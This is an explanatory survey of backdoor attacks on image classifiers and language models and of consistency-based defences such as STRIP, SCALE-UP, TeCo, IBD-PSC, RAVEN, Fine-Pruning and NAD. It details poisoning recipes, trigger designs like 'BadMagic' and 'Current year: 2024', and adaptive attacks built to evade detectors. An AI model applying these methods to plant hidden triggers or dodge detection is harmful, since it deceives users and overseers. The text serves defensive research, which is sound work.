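# Consistency-based defences against backdoors in neural networks

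## Backdoors, and three meanings of consistency

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the network works as its user expects. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, an odd word in a message, a style of writing or a topic of conversation. The planted behaviour can be a wrong label, a refusal, an insult or a line of malicious code. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor because the tester does not know which trigger to try.

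A backdoor tends to disturb some regularity in how a network responds. One family of defences looks for this disturbance to detect backdoors, or trains it away to remove them. Researchers describe some of these methods in terms of "consistency", but they use the word for several different measurements.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a dataset of 8,612 pictures of American road signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They copied pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained a standard detector on the enlarged dataset. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its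 accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Training produces this result because it lowers the network's error on all the examples at once. Clean stop signs pull the weights towards "stop" and the altered copies pull them towards "speed limit". Only the yellow square separates the two groups, so the network learns to detect the square. In a late layer of one of their road-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present.

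The same recipe works on a chatbot. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for language models, took 500 training instructions from a public dataset called Stanford Alpaca. They inserted the nonsense word "BadMagic" at a random place in each and replaced the answer with a refusal such as "I am sorry". They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, on a mixture of these examples and clean ones. It went on to refuse 94.5% of test instructions that contained "BadMagic" and 2.5% of those that did not. In symbols, the attacker minimises

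L_clean + λ · L_backdoor,

where the first term is the model's error on clean examples, the second its error on poisoned ones, and λ sets how much the second counts.

Neither the trigger nor the poisoned weights have much effect without the other. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, measured the two effects separately in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that they had poisoned on a news-sorting task. They tracked the margin between the model's scores for the attacker's label and the true label. Adding the trigger to a clean model's input moved this margin towards the attacker's label by at most 0.7, and giving clean text to the poisoned model moved it by at most 2.9. The trigger and poisoned weights together moved it by 15 to 27. A defender who studies only suspicious inputs, or only the model's behaviour on clean inputs, therefore has little evidence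 of the backdoor.

Attackers need few poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted a working one in a face-recognition system with about 50 poisoned pictures in a dataset of around 600,000. Language models also give attackers more places to insert a backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning, training on human feedback, and even the examples a user puts in the prompt.

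### Dirty labels and clean labels

Both examples so far are dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to an example and also changes its label or answer. Someone looking through the data may notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids this by adding the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged, so that the network learns to associate the trigger with that class.

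A backdoor is harder to plant when the altered training images keep their correct labels. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explain in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* that a network can fit wrong labels only by using the trigger, whereas it can fit correct labels from the ordinary content of the picture and ignore the trigger. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, when the attacker altered 20% of the training images of the digit 4, the network classified only 23% of other digits with the trigger as a 4. Altering 40% raised the figure to 69%.

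### What the defender holds

A customer who uses a model through an online service sees only its outputs, but can still alter an input, send it again and compare the results. SCALE-UP, a detector for image classifiers, works this way. Someone who downloads a model also has its weights, and can inspect its internal activity or retrain it. Gu and colleagues describe such a user checking the model's accuracy on held-out examples and accepting it if the score is high enough. A backdoored network passes this check because the held-out examples contain no trigger.

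Many methods for repairing a model also need clean data, meaning examples the defender knows contain no trigger. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025), which presents a repair method for language models, assumes the defender has 100 clean instructions but no access to the full training set, no knowledge of the trigger and no trustworthy second model for comparison. This is a fairly mild assumption, since a person can read 100 instructions in an afternoon. CleanGen, another defence, needs no clean examples but uses a second model throughout generation.

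The developer who trains the model is better placed because they have the poisoned examples. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) found that filtering out low-quality training examples was an effective defence against their attack.

### Scoring an attack and a defence

If a tester puts the yellow square on 200 stop signs and the network classifies 180 of them as speed-limit signs, the attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. Testers normally leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, because correct answers on them would count as successes for the attacker. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the network classifies correctly, so 930 out of 1,000 is 93%. A good repair lowers ASR without changing clean accuracy. Open-ended chat has no single right answer, so Min and colleagues instead have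 another language model grade the replies from 0 to 10.

Evaluating a detector that checks inputs while the model runs also requires its false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. If it flags 50 of 1,000 clean inputs, the rate is 5%. When triggers are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If 10 of 10,000 inputs carry a trigger, this detector raises about 500 false alarms and at most 10 true ones.

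ASR also means little without a baseline. When Li and colleagues put the trigger in inputs to unpoisoned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the attacker's answer 53.66% of the time on a sentiment task with two possible labels, and Mistral-7B-Instruct produced harmful answers to 83.21% of harmful requests. A defence that cut ASR from 90% to 83% on that second test would have removed nearly everything the backdoor had added. Conversely, one of the benchmark's triggers, the phrase "Current year: 2024", changed the tone of only 5.08% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, so reducing this figure to zero would be weak evidence that a defence works.

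### The attacks used in later tests

A few attacks recur throughout the literature, and the BackdoorLLM benchmark supplies many of the ones used on language models. An attack's name there specifies only the trigger. The target behaviour depends on the task: refusing, answering in a hostile or flattering tone, complying with a harmful request, or giving a wrong label.

| Attack | Trigger | Target |
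|---|---|---|
| BadNets (images) | A small patch, such as a yellow square | A class the attacker chooses |
| BadNets (text) | The word "BadMagic" at a random place | Depends on the task |
| Blended | A second picture, or random noise, mixed faintly into the whole image | A class the attacker chooses |
| SIG | A faint wave of light and dark bands across the image | A class the attacker chooses; labels stay correct |
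| VPI (Virtual Prompt Injection) | Originally a topic; in BackdoorLLM, the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start | Depends on the task |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" at the start | Depends on the task |
| MTBA (Multi-Trigger Backdoor Attack) | "BadMagic" or one of the two phrases above, picked at random | Depends on the task |
| CTBA (Composite Trigger Backdoor Attack) | "BadMagic" and both phrases, all in one instruction | Depends on the task |
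| Syntactic (HiddenKiller) | A rare sentence structure | A class the attacker chooses |
| Style (StyleBkd) | The style of the Bible or of poetry | A class the attacker chooses |

Chen and colleagues' Blended attack computes each poisoned image as α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original image and k is the pattern. With α = 0.2, each pixel is one fifth pattern. A small α hides the pattern in the training data, but a larger one works better during the attack. In SIG, a clean-label attack, Barni and colleagues added Δ·sin(2πjf/m) to each pixel in column j of a road-sign image m columns wide, with a strength Δ of 20 and a frequency f of 6.

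Two of the benchmark's attacks are simpler than the research behind them. In the original VPI, the trigger is the subject of the conversation, and the attacker adds nothing to the user's message. Yan and colleagues poisoned 52 training examples, 0.1% of the total, and the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. BackdoorLLM's version uses a fixed phrase as the trigger, which is probably easier to defend against. "Sleeper" uses a trigger from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment, but the benchmark's models are not Anthropic's and did not go through the same training.

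The composite attack keeps the backdoor secret in another way, by making users unlikely to trigger it by accident. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) spread several trigger words over different parts of the prompt. They also trained the model on examples that contained only some of the words, paired with normal answers, so the backdoor would activate only when all the words were present.

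The syntactic and style attacks leave no odd word to find. Qi and colleagues (2021) introduced the syntactic trigger in *Hidden Killer*, using a paraphrasing program to rewrite each sentence so that it opens with a subordinate clause, such as a "when" clause, but keeps its meaning. For the style trigger, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) cites success rates above 90%. Older attacks are still used as benchmarks. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests on BadNets and HiddenKiller, adding the trigger to 10% of the examples outside the target class and changing their labels. None of the attacks in the table is designed to keep the network looking consistent. An adaptive attack, built with knowledge of the defence, could be designed to do so and is a harder test.

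### A few tools

A neural network processes its input in layers. In a language model, each layer outputs a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer revises the hidden states from the layer below, and the model uses those from the last layer to predict the next token. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

Cosine similarity measures whether two such lists point in the same direction, whatever their length:

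cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, and (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Attackers use it to plant backdoors, and defenders use it to remove them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that can mean training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

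Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero or removes whole neurons. As a defence, it relies on the backdoor occupying parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use, such as the neurons that responded only to the trigger on road signs. The defender removes the parts that seem idle, hoping to remove the backdoor with them.

### Three things that "consistency" can mean

Consistency regularisation comes from semi-supervised learning and was later applied to backdoors. In semi-supervised learning, a network learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. An unlabelled photograph comes without a correct answer to train on, but the network should give the same answer when the photograph is shifted slightly or flipped. The trainer therefore adds a penalty to the usual loss when the answers differ, which lets the network learn from unlabelled photographs too.

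In work on backdoors, prediction consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to altered versions of one input, and a steady answer suggests a backdoor. If a tester distorts a clean picture of a stop sign heavily enough, the network's answer starts to change. If the sign carries the yellow square that acts as the trigger, the answer may stay at "speed limit", because the square determines the answer and has survived the distortion. Semi-supervised learning rewards stable answers, whereas these detectors flag them. These uses are compatible because the trainer makes mild alterations that preserve the picture's content, while the tester tries to destroy the content and leave the trigger intact. The test would miss a trigger that the distortion also destroys.

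Layer consistency is the similarity between the hidden states of successive layers within a single pass through the network. Min and colleagues report that these states change smoothly in a clean model and that a trigger causes abrupt jumps in a backdoored one. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep the hidden states of successive layers similar. Here, low consistency is suspicious. The same stop sign could in principle fail both tests, because its answer could be too steady under distortion while its hidden states change too abruptly between layers. Evidence that one measure works is therefore not evidence that the other does.

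The third meaning concerns behaviour on paired prompts. One prompt asks a question plainly, and the other adds something that ought to make no difference, such as the user's guess at the answer. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the second prompt as it does to the first. As with layers, the fault is too little consistency, but here the comparison is between two prompts. The user's guess can act much like a trigger even though no attacker planted it, so researchers have tried this training on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

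## Answers that change too little: STRIP, SCALE-UP and RAVEN

Most triggers work on almost any input, so a triggered picture tends to keep its label when a tester distorts the rest of it. The detectors built on this idea mostly check inputs while the model runs, and most need only the model's outputs. LCF, another runtime detector, uses hidden states instead.

### STRIP: blending in other pictures

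Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, poisoned a network that reads handwritten digits by stamping a small square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images and relabelling those images as 7. They then blended a picture of an 8 in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The network's answer varied with the blended digit when the square was absent, but was 7 every time when the square was present.

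STRIP turns this observation into a score. It blends the incoming image with N randomly chosen clean ones, typically 100, and computes the entropy of the network's output for each blend:

H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i,

where y_i is the probability the network gives to class i. The image's score, H, is the average of the N entropies. Entropy is 0 when all the probability falls on one class, and it rises as the probability spreads out. Suppose the blend of a clean 8 and a 3 produces probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three digits. Its entropy is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.49 bits. If the square is present and the network gives 0.999 to the digit 7 and 0.001 to one other digit, the entropy is 0.011. STRIP flags any image whose average falls below a threshold.

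Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures the network's uncertainty about each blend separately. If a network sorted 100 blends into ten different classes, with full confidence each time, H would be 0, the same as for a triggered image. The method works because the network's predictions are usually uncertain for a blend of two clean pictures.

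The defender can set the threshold from clean images alone. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, clean images' scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at 0.28, about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. The highest score among 2,000 triggered images was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹, so STRIP caught all of them. On the digits, STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered images at the same false positive rate. The extra computation is modest. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough and took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

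STRIP assumes that the trigger works whatever else is in the picture. An attacker can break this assumption by planting a backdoor that activates only for some classes. Gao and colleagues built one whose trigger made the network label seven kinds of picture, including aeroplanes, cats and dogs, as "horse" 98.2% of the time. The same trigger worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. When STRIP blends a triggered picture of a cat with one of a ship, the cat becomes fainter, so the trigger probably loses some of the context it needs. The entropy distributions of clean and triggered images still differed, but a defender with no triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold between them. Gao and colleagues left this problem for future work.

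### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixels

STRIP needs the network's probabilities and a stock of clean pictures, but an online service may return only a label. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a test for that situation. SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and counts how often the label stays the same. They call the result scaled prediction consistency, or SPC:

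SPC(x) = (1/|S|) Σ_{n∈S} 1[C(clip(n·x)) = C(x)].

Here S is the set of five factors and C(x) is the network's label for image x. The term 1[...] equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they differ. Pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), and clipping sets any value above 1 to 1. A grey pixel of 0.4 therefore turns white when multiplied by the first factor, while a dark pixel of 0.05 reaches only 0.55 when multiplied by the last.

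The backdoored network labels a stop sign with the yellow square "speed limit". If it gives all five brightened copies that label too, SPC is 5/5, or 1. A clean stop sign might keep its label at ×3 and ×5 but become "warning" from ×7 upwards as the lettering washes out, which would make its SPC 2/5, or 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, SCALE-UP flags the triggered sign and passes the clean one.

Guo and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

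| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Label-Consistent | A patch; labels stay correct | 0.941 | 0.947 |
| PhysicalBA | A patch whose position and look vary | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| TUAP | An adversarial perturbation across the image; labels stay correct | 0.671 | 0.816 |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the whole image | 0.475 | 0.918 |
| ISSBA | A different hidden pattern for each image | 0.498 | 0.945 |

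STRIP did as well as SCALE-UP on patches but no better than chance on warping and hidden patterns. On Tiny ImageNet, STRIP averaged 0.745 and SCALE-UP averaged 0.905.

To explain the effect, Guo and colleagues start from an earlier finding that brightening a trigger does not weaken it and can even strengthen it. They also prove a theorem about a simplified network, in which each training example votes for its own label and nearer examples count for more. In this network, a triggered image keeps the attacker's label at every brightness factor as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks poison far fewer examples. In one of the paper's tests, the attacker poisoned only 0.4% of the training data, and SCALE-UP still scored above 0.95 on the triggered images that fooled the network. The detector therefore works even when the theorem's conditions don't hold,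 so the theorem leaves most of its success unexplained.

They also tried an adaptive attack, adding a term to the training loss that pushed the network to give brightened triggered images their true labels. SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. But a little random noise sharply reduced the new backdoor's success rate and hardly affected an ordinary backdoor, so a defender could counter this attack by adding noise to every input. An attacker who expected that could presumably train against noise as well.

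### Clean images that keep their label

Guo and colleagues noticed that clean images from some classes keep their label under brightening. For defenders with 100 clean images per class, they made a version of SCALE-UP that adjusts each score by the mean and standard deviation for the predicted class. This version raised the CIFAR-10 average only from 0.928 to 0.933.

The problem is worst in the class the attacker has chosen as the target. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested SCALE-UP against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Depending on the attack, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 19% to 29% of clean images from the other classes and 54% to 94% of those from the target class. If the attacker's target is "speed limit", the defence could flag most genuine speed-limit signs.

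Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined individual failures in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*. Dark objects keep their shape when brightened, so clean pictures of them keep their labels. Brightening can also erase a trigger. In one CIFAR-10 picture, the pattern from the Blended attack had almost vanished at ×7. Whether a patch survives also depends on its colour. A pure yellow square, with red and green at 1 and blue at 0, looks the same at every factor, but a paler yellow with blue at 0.4 turns white at ×3. With a threshold of 0.5, scaled prediction consistency flagged 12.7% of Blended images and 18.3% of clean ones, so a flagged picture was less likely to contain the trigger than an unflagged one.

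The remedy, MSPC, applies a mask m, a grid of weights between 0 and 1, to the image x. Before multiplying the pixels by each factor, it computes (x − τ) ⊙ m, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and the small constant τ darkens the image so that the trigger survives larger factors. If the mask keeps only the trigger region, a clean image loses its main object and its predicted label changes, while a triggered image keeps its label. Each factor scores +1 if the label stays the same and −1 if it changes, and an average above 0 marks the image as triggered. The defender needs neither clean data nor a hand-picked threshold.

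The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so MSPC alternates between two steps. It searches for a small mask that preserves the network's predictions on the images currently flagged as suspicious, then uses that mask to revise which images are flagged. This requires a collection that already contains triggered images, so MSPC is suited to cleaning training data, whereas STRIP and SCALE-UP can test a single input as it arrives.

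On CIFAR-10, MSPC raised the AUROC for the Blended attack from 0.503 to 0.953, but it reached only 0.575 on DFST, an attack that works through a network's deep features. Removing most of the poisoned images also does not always stop an attack. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, MSPC found 93.5% of the Blended images, but after Pal and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained the network, the attack still succeeded 89.3% of the time.

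### TeCo: uneven resistance to damage

Liu, Li and colleagues proposed a detector called TeCo in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023). It treats inconsistency, rather than consistency, as the warning sign. TeCo applies 15 common kinds of image damage, such as noise, at five increasing severities. For each kind, it records the severity at which the label first changes, or 6 if the label never changes. It then takes the standard deviation of the 15 numbers and treats a high value as suspicious.

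With only four kinds of damage, a clean image might lose its label at severities 3, 3, 4 and 3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43. A trigger might fail at the lowest severity of two kinds and survive every severity of the other two, for scores of 1, 6, 6 and 1 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Liu and colleagues found this unevenness in networks with several types of backdoor. It also helps to explain STRIP's mixed results, because triggered images keep their labels only under distortions that leave the trigger working.

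TeCo needs only predicted labels and no clean images, but a single image can require 75 extra queries. Its average AUROC over five datasets was 0.943, and its lowest was 0.682, for BadNets on a small vision transformer. Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, training networks to make triggered images degrade in the same way as clean ones, and concluded that this weakens the attack. Their BadNets result supports that conclusion, since the setting that lowered TeCo's AUROC to 0.576 also cut the network's clean accuracy from 92% to 51%. The support is much weaker for SSBA, an attack with an invisible trigger that varies by image. TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 89.8% and ASR from 97.2% to 91.7%. On two other datasets, TeCo still scored about 0.91 against the same adaptive attack.

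### IBD-PSC: scaling the model instead of the picture

SCALE-UP is limited because pixel values have a maximum. IBD-PSC, by Hou and colleagues, avoids this limit by leaving the picture unchanged and scaling numbers inside the network. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers. Each layer subtracts a mean from its input, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β. IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last k of these layers.

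The defender chooses k by scaling one more layer at a time until the network misclassifies more than 60% of 100 clean images. IBD-PSC then makes five altered networks, with k to k + 4 layers scaled, and averages their confidence in the label that the original network gave the image being tested. It flags the image if the average exceeds 0.9. The defender needs the model's weights, so a customer of an online service cannot use this method.

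Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC's AUROC ranged from 0.972 to 1.000, whereas SCALE-UP scored 0.644 on Blended and 0.672 on WaNet. Hou and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that trains the backdoored network to classify clean images correctly after some of its layers are scaled. IBD-PSC's lowest AUROC in this test was 0.819, on WaNet. They attribute the resistance to the choice of k, which depends on the finished network, so the layers the attacker trained against usually differ from the ones the defender scales.

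Hou and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for all of their results. They prove that, under certain assumptions, large enough scaling makes a backdoored network assign any input to the attacker's target class. Clean images from the target class should then keep their label too, and set off false alarms. But the false positive rate in that class was only 0.2% for BadNets, compared with 69.2% for WaNet. They observed that the scaled networks tend to move clean target-class images into classes that are harder to learn, which they had not expected and left for later work to explain.

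### How far the scores can be trusted

Different groups have obtained very different scores for the same detector and the same named attack. These are AUROC values on CIFAR-10:

| Detector and attack | Guo and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, BadNets | 0.989 | 0.790 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| STRIP, Blended | – | 0.726 | 0.453 | 0.996 |
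| STRIP, WaNet | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.469 | 0.896 |
| SCALE-UP, BadNets | 0.971 | – | 0.962 | 0.832 |
| SCALE-UP, Blended | – | – | 0.644 | 0.503 |
| SCALE-UP, WaNet | 0.918 | – | 0.672 | 0.726 |

Pal and colleagues looked for poisoned images in training data, using networks trained without the usual random alterations, while the other groups checked test images. That may explain why STRIP did so well in their tests. Differences in architecture and poisoning probably explain some of the remaining variation in results. A high score against "Blended" in one paper is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on someone else's network.

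Some triggers leave the scores almost unchanged. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents a backdoor that requires no training. The attacker adds a branch to a finished network that multiplies each pixel value by 10,000, rounds it and counts how many results are even. To add the trigger, the attacker shifts pixels by at most one brightness step out of 255 so that almost all the results are even. The branch then adds a large number just before the final layer, which spoils the prediction.

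STRIP and SCALE-UP gave similar distributions of scores for 20 images with and without this trigger, though 20 images is a very small test. For STRIP, this is probably because blending in another picture scrambles the pattern of even numbers, which switches the backdoor off in the copies. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that standardising pixel values, a routine step before classification, can disable the trigger. They offer a workaround but tested it only on CIFAR-10.

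### RAP and other tests for text

For text, which has no pixels to brighten, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words, since the trigger would usually survive and keep the prediction steady. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) developed a word-based perturbation for the same purpose. They argue that backdoor training leaves a large gap in robustness between poisoned and clean text, and use the perturbation to reveal it. On sentiment analysis and toxic comment detection, RAP outperformed earlier runtime defences with much less computation.

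Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023) consider most defences that perturb the input, including RAP, to be of limited use against natural-looking triggers such as a writing style. Their method, *BDMMT*, alters the model instead, as IBD-PSC does. The defender first plants a known backdoor in the suspect model, then makes many randomly altered copies of it and records how much each copy's predictions change. Predictions change less on triggered text than on clean text, and a small detector learns this difference from the defender's own triggered examples. BDMMT caught at least 89% of text with character, word or sentence triggers on each of three datasets. It caught about 70% of text with style triggers on one dataset and 76% on another.

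### RAVEN: unanimous answers that other models do not share

A chatbot can word the same answer in many ways, so a consistency test has to compare meanings. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind CROW, introduced RAVEN to find behaviour tied to a topic, as in the original VPI attack. RAVEN flags a model as suspect if it keeps giving the same answer to a question while other models answer differently.

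Min and colleagues chose twelve sensitive topics, including vaccination, immigration policy and Tesla. They paired each with three perspectives and wrote ten questions per pair, 360 in all. Five models answered every question six times, with a sampling setting that lets the replies vary. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted the six replies into groups, putting two together only if each implied the other. The semantic entropy of the replies is

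SE = −Σ P(C_i) log P(C_i),

where P(C_i) is the share of replies in group i and the logarithm is the natural one. Six replies with one meaning give 0. A split of two, two, one and one gives 1.33, which was Mistral-7B's score on a question about immigration.

RAVEN flags a model on a question if its entropy is at most 0.3 and at least 60% of the other models disagree with it, which means three of the four. It ranks the flags by a suspicion score from 0 to 100:

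S = 0.4 · Confidence + 0.6 · Divergence.

Confidence is 100 when the entropy is 0. Divergence combines the share of other models that disagree and the strength of their disagreement. A model whose answers all agree, and whose divergence is 75, scores 40 for confidence and 45 for divergence. The total of 85 is the cut-off that Min and colleagues used for reporting.

The entropy measures variation among repeated answers to one question, not consistency across the ten wordings. With six replies, its smallest possible value above 0 is 0.45, when five agree and one differs, so a threshold of 0.3 requires all six to agree. Min and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and got the same 14 flags each time. They count this as a sign of robustness, but the three thresholds are equivalent with six replies, so the result could not have been different.

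RAVEN was tested on four models that had been given a known fault. Each was fine-tuned with LoRA on 100 negative question-and-answer pairs about a public figure, called Entity-X, and 100 balanced pairs on other subjects. On a five-point sentiment scale, Mistral-7B's answers then averaged about 2.0 for Entity-X and 3.8 for other subjects. The fine-tuning had the least effect on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 2.4 for Entity-X and 3.4 for other subjects. RAVEN flagged every question about Entity-X for two of the models. It flagged 83.3% of them for the DeepSeek model and 71.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

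The 14 flags in the five unmodified models came from 1,800 combinations of model and question, a rate below 1%. They covered nine of the twelve topics. Twelve flags, across eight topics, reached the cut-off of 85. The ninth topic, social media, had one weaker flag. Mistral-7B scored 100 for an answer stating that no valid philosophical argument supports uncertainty about vaccines. GPT-4o received three flags for answers that treated moderate positions on climate change as obstacles to action.

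None of these flags proves that anyone planted a backdoor. Min and colleagues present them as cases for a person to review, because ordinary training data can also leave a model with a fixed and unusual opinion. For example, RAVEN flagged the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, with a score of 85.0, on a question about Entity-X, the same entity they used for the implants. Flags on the version with the implanted bias averaged 87.5. A reviewer who saw only the scores would have had little reason to treat the two models differently.

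A better test would compare a model's answers with and without the suspected topic. Min and colleagues define a measure of how much the probability of a given kind of answer rises when the topic is present, but RAVEN does not use it when deciding whether to raise a flag. Even a large rise would show only that the topic changes the answers. To learn why, an investigator would still need training records or evidence from inside the model. RAVEN can also miss a real backdoor if its topic is not on the list, or if the comparison models learned the same behaviour from the same poisoned data.

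## Repairing image classifiers by fine-tuning and pruning

A detector such as STRIP leaves the backdoor in the network, so it has to check every input for as long as the model is in use. Repair changes the weights once, and the trigger should then have no effect. It is hard to find which weights to change without knowing the trigger.

Most of the image classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks. Each layer slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern appears. Pruning a neuron from such a layer means removing a whole channel.

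### Fine-Pruning: removing silent neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) bases its repair on the trigger-only neurons found in the BadNets experiments. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean images has dropped by a set amount, such as four percentage points.

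Pruning the first neurons changes nothing, because they respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next neurons pruned respond only to the trigger, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. When clean accuracy begins to fall too, the defender has started removing neurons used to classify clean inputs.

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoors. In a face-recognition network, a particular pair of sunglasses made anyone look like a chosen person. In a speech network, a noise pattern caused each spoken digit to be labelled as the next one up. In a road-sign network, a Post-it note caused signs to be mislabelled, with no particular wrong label as the target. Pruning cut ASR from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on road signs. ASR fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, so these networks had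 a lot of spare capacity.

An attacker who expects pruning can evade it by training the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate and leaving silent neurons in the network as decoys, which the defender prunes first. When the researchers built such a backdoor for the face network, ASR did not fall until clean accuracy was below 23%.

Fine-tuning on clean data has a different weakness. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training example activates the neuron, so backdoor neurons that are inactive on clean data remain unchanged. Fine-Pruning therefore first prunes the inactive neurons, then fine-tunes to change the weights of those used by both the backdoor and ordinary inputs. On speech, fine-tuning alone left the attack success rate at 43.5%, while the combination reduced it to 2%, and to 0% for the backdoor designed to evade pruning. Clean accuracy never fell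 by more than 0.2 points. The defence was only partly successful on road signs, where the attack success rate was still 29% for the ordinary backdoor and 37% for the evasive one, though any wrong label counted as a success for that attack.

The account of silent neurons doesn't fit every result. Fine-tuning alone also removed the ordinary face backdoor, reducing the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, although under that account training on clean faces should not have changed the backdoor's neurons.

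### Neural Attention Distillation: agreeing with a fine-tuned copy

*Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) repairs a backdoored network using a fine-tuned copy of it. The defender fine-tunes the copy on clean images and freezes it as the "teacher". The original network, the "student", then trains on the same images, with a penalty whenever its attention differs from the teacher's.

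Attention here means a map of where in the picture a layer responds. At each position, NAD squares the values of all the layer's channels and adds them up:

A(F) = Σ_i |F_i|²,

where F_i is channel i. In a backdoored network given a triggered picture, the map is brightest over the trigger. The penalty for one layer is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's, after scaling each to length 1:

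L_NAD = ‖ A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖ ‖.

The student minimises its ordinary classification error plus β times the sum of these penalties over several layers. For example, if a map has two positions, with values (3, 4) in the teacher and (4, 3) in the student, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the penalty is about 0.28.

NAD is consistency regularisation between two networks. It compares their internal responses to the same picture at the same layer, whereas semi-supervised learning compares one network's outputs for two versions of a picture. For maps of length 1, the distance equals √(2 − 2 cos), where cos is their cosine similarity, so training pushes that similarity towards 1.

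Li and colleagues tested NAD on six attacks, five of them on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images as clean data. NAD reduced average ASR from 99.0% to 7.2% and clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Fine-tuning alone left ASR at 37.4%. With 1% of the training images, NAD left ASR at 35.9% and reduced accuracy by 4.7 points.

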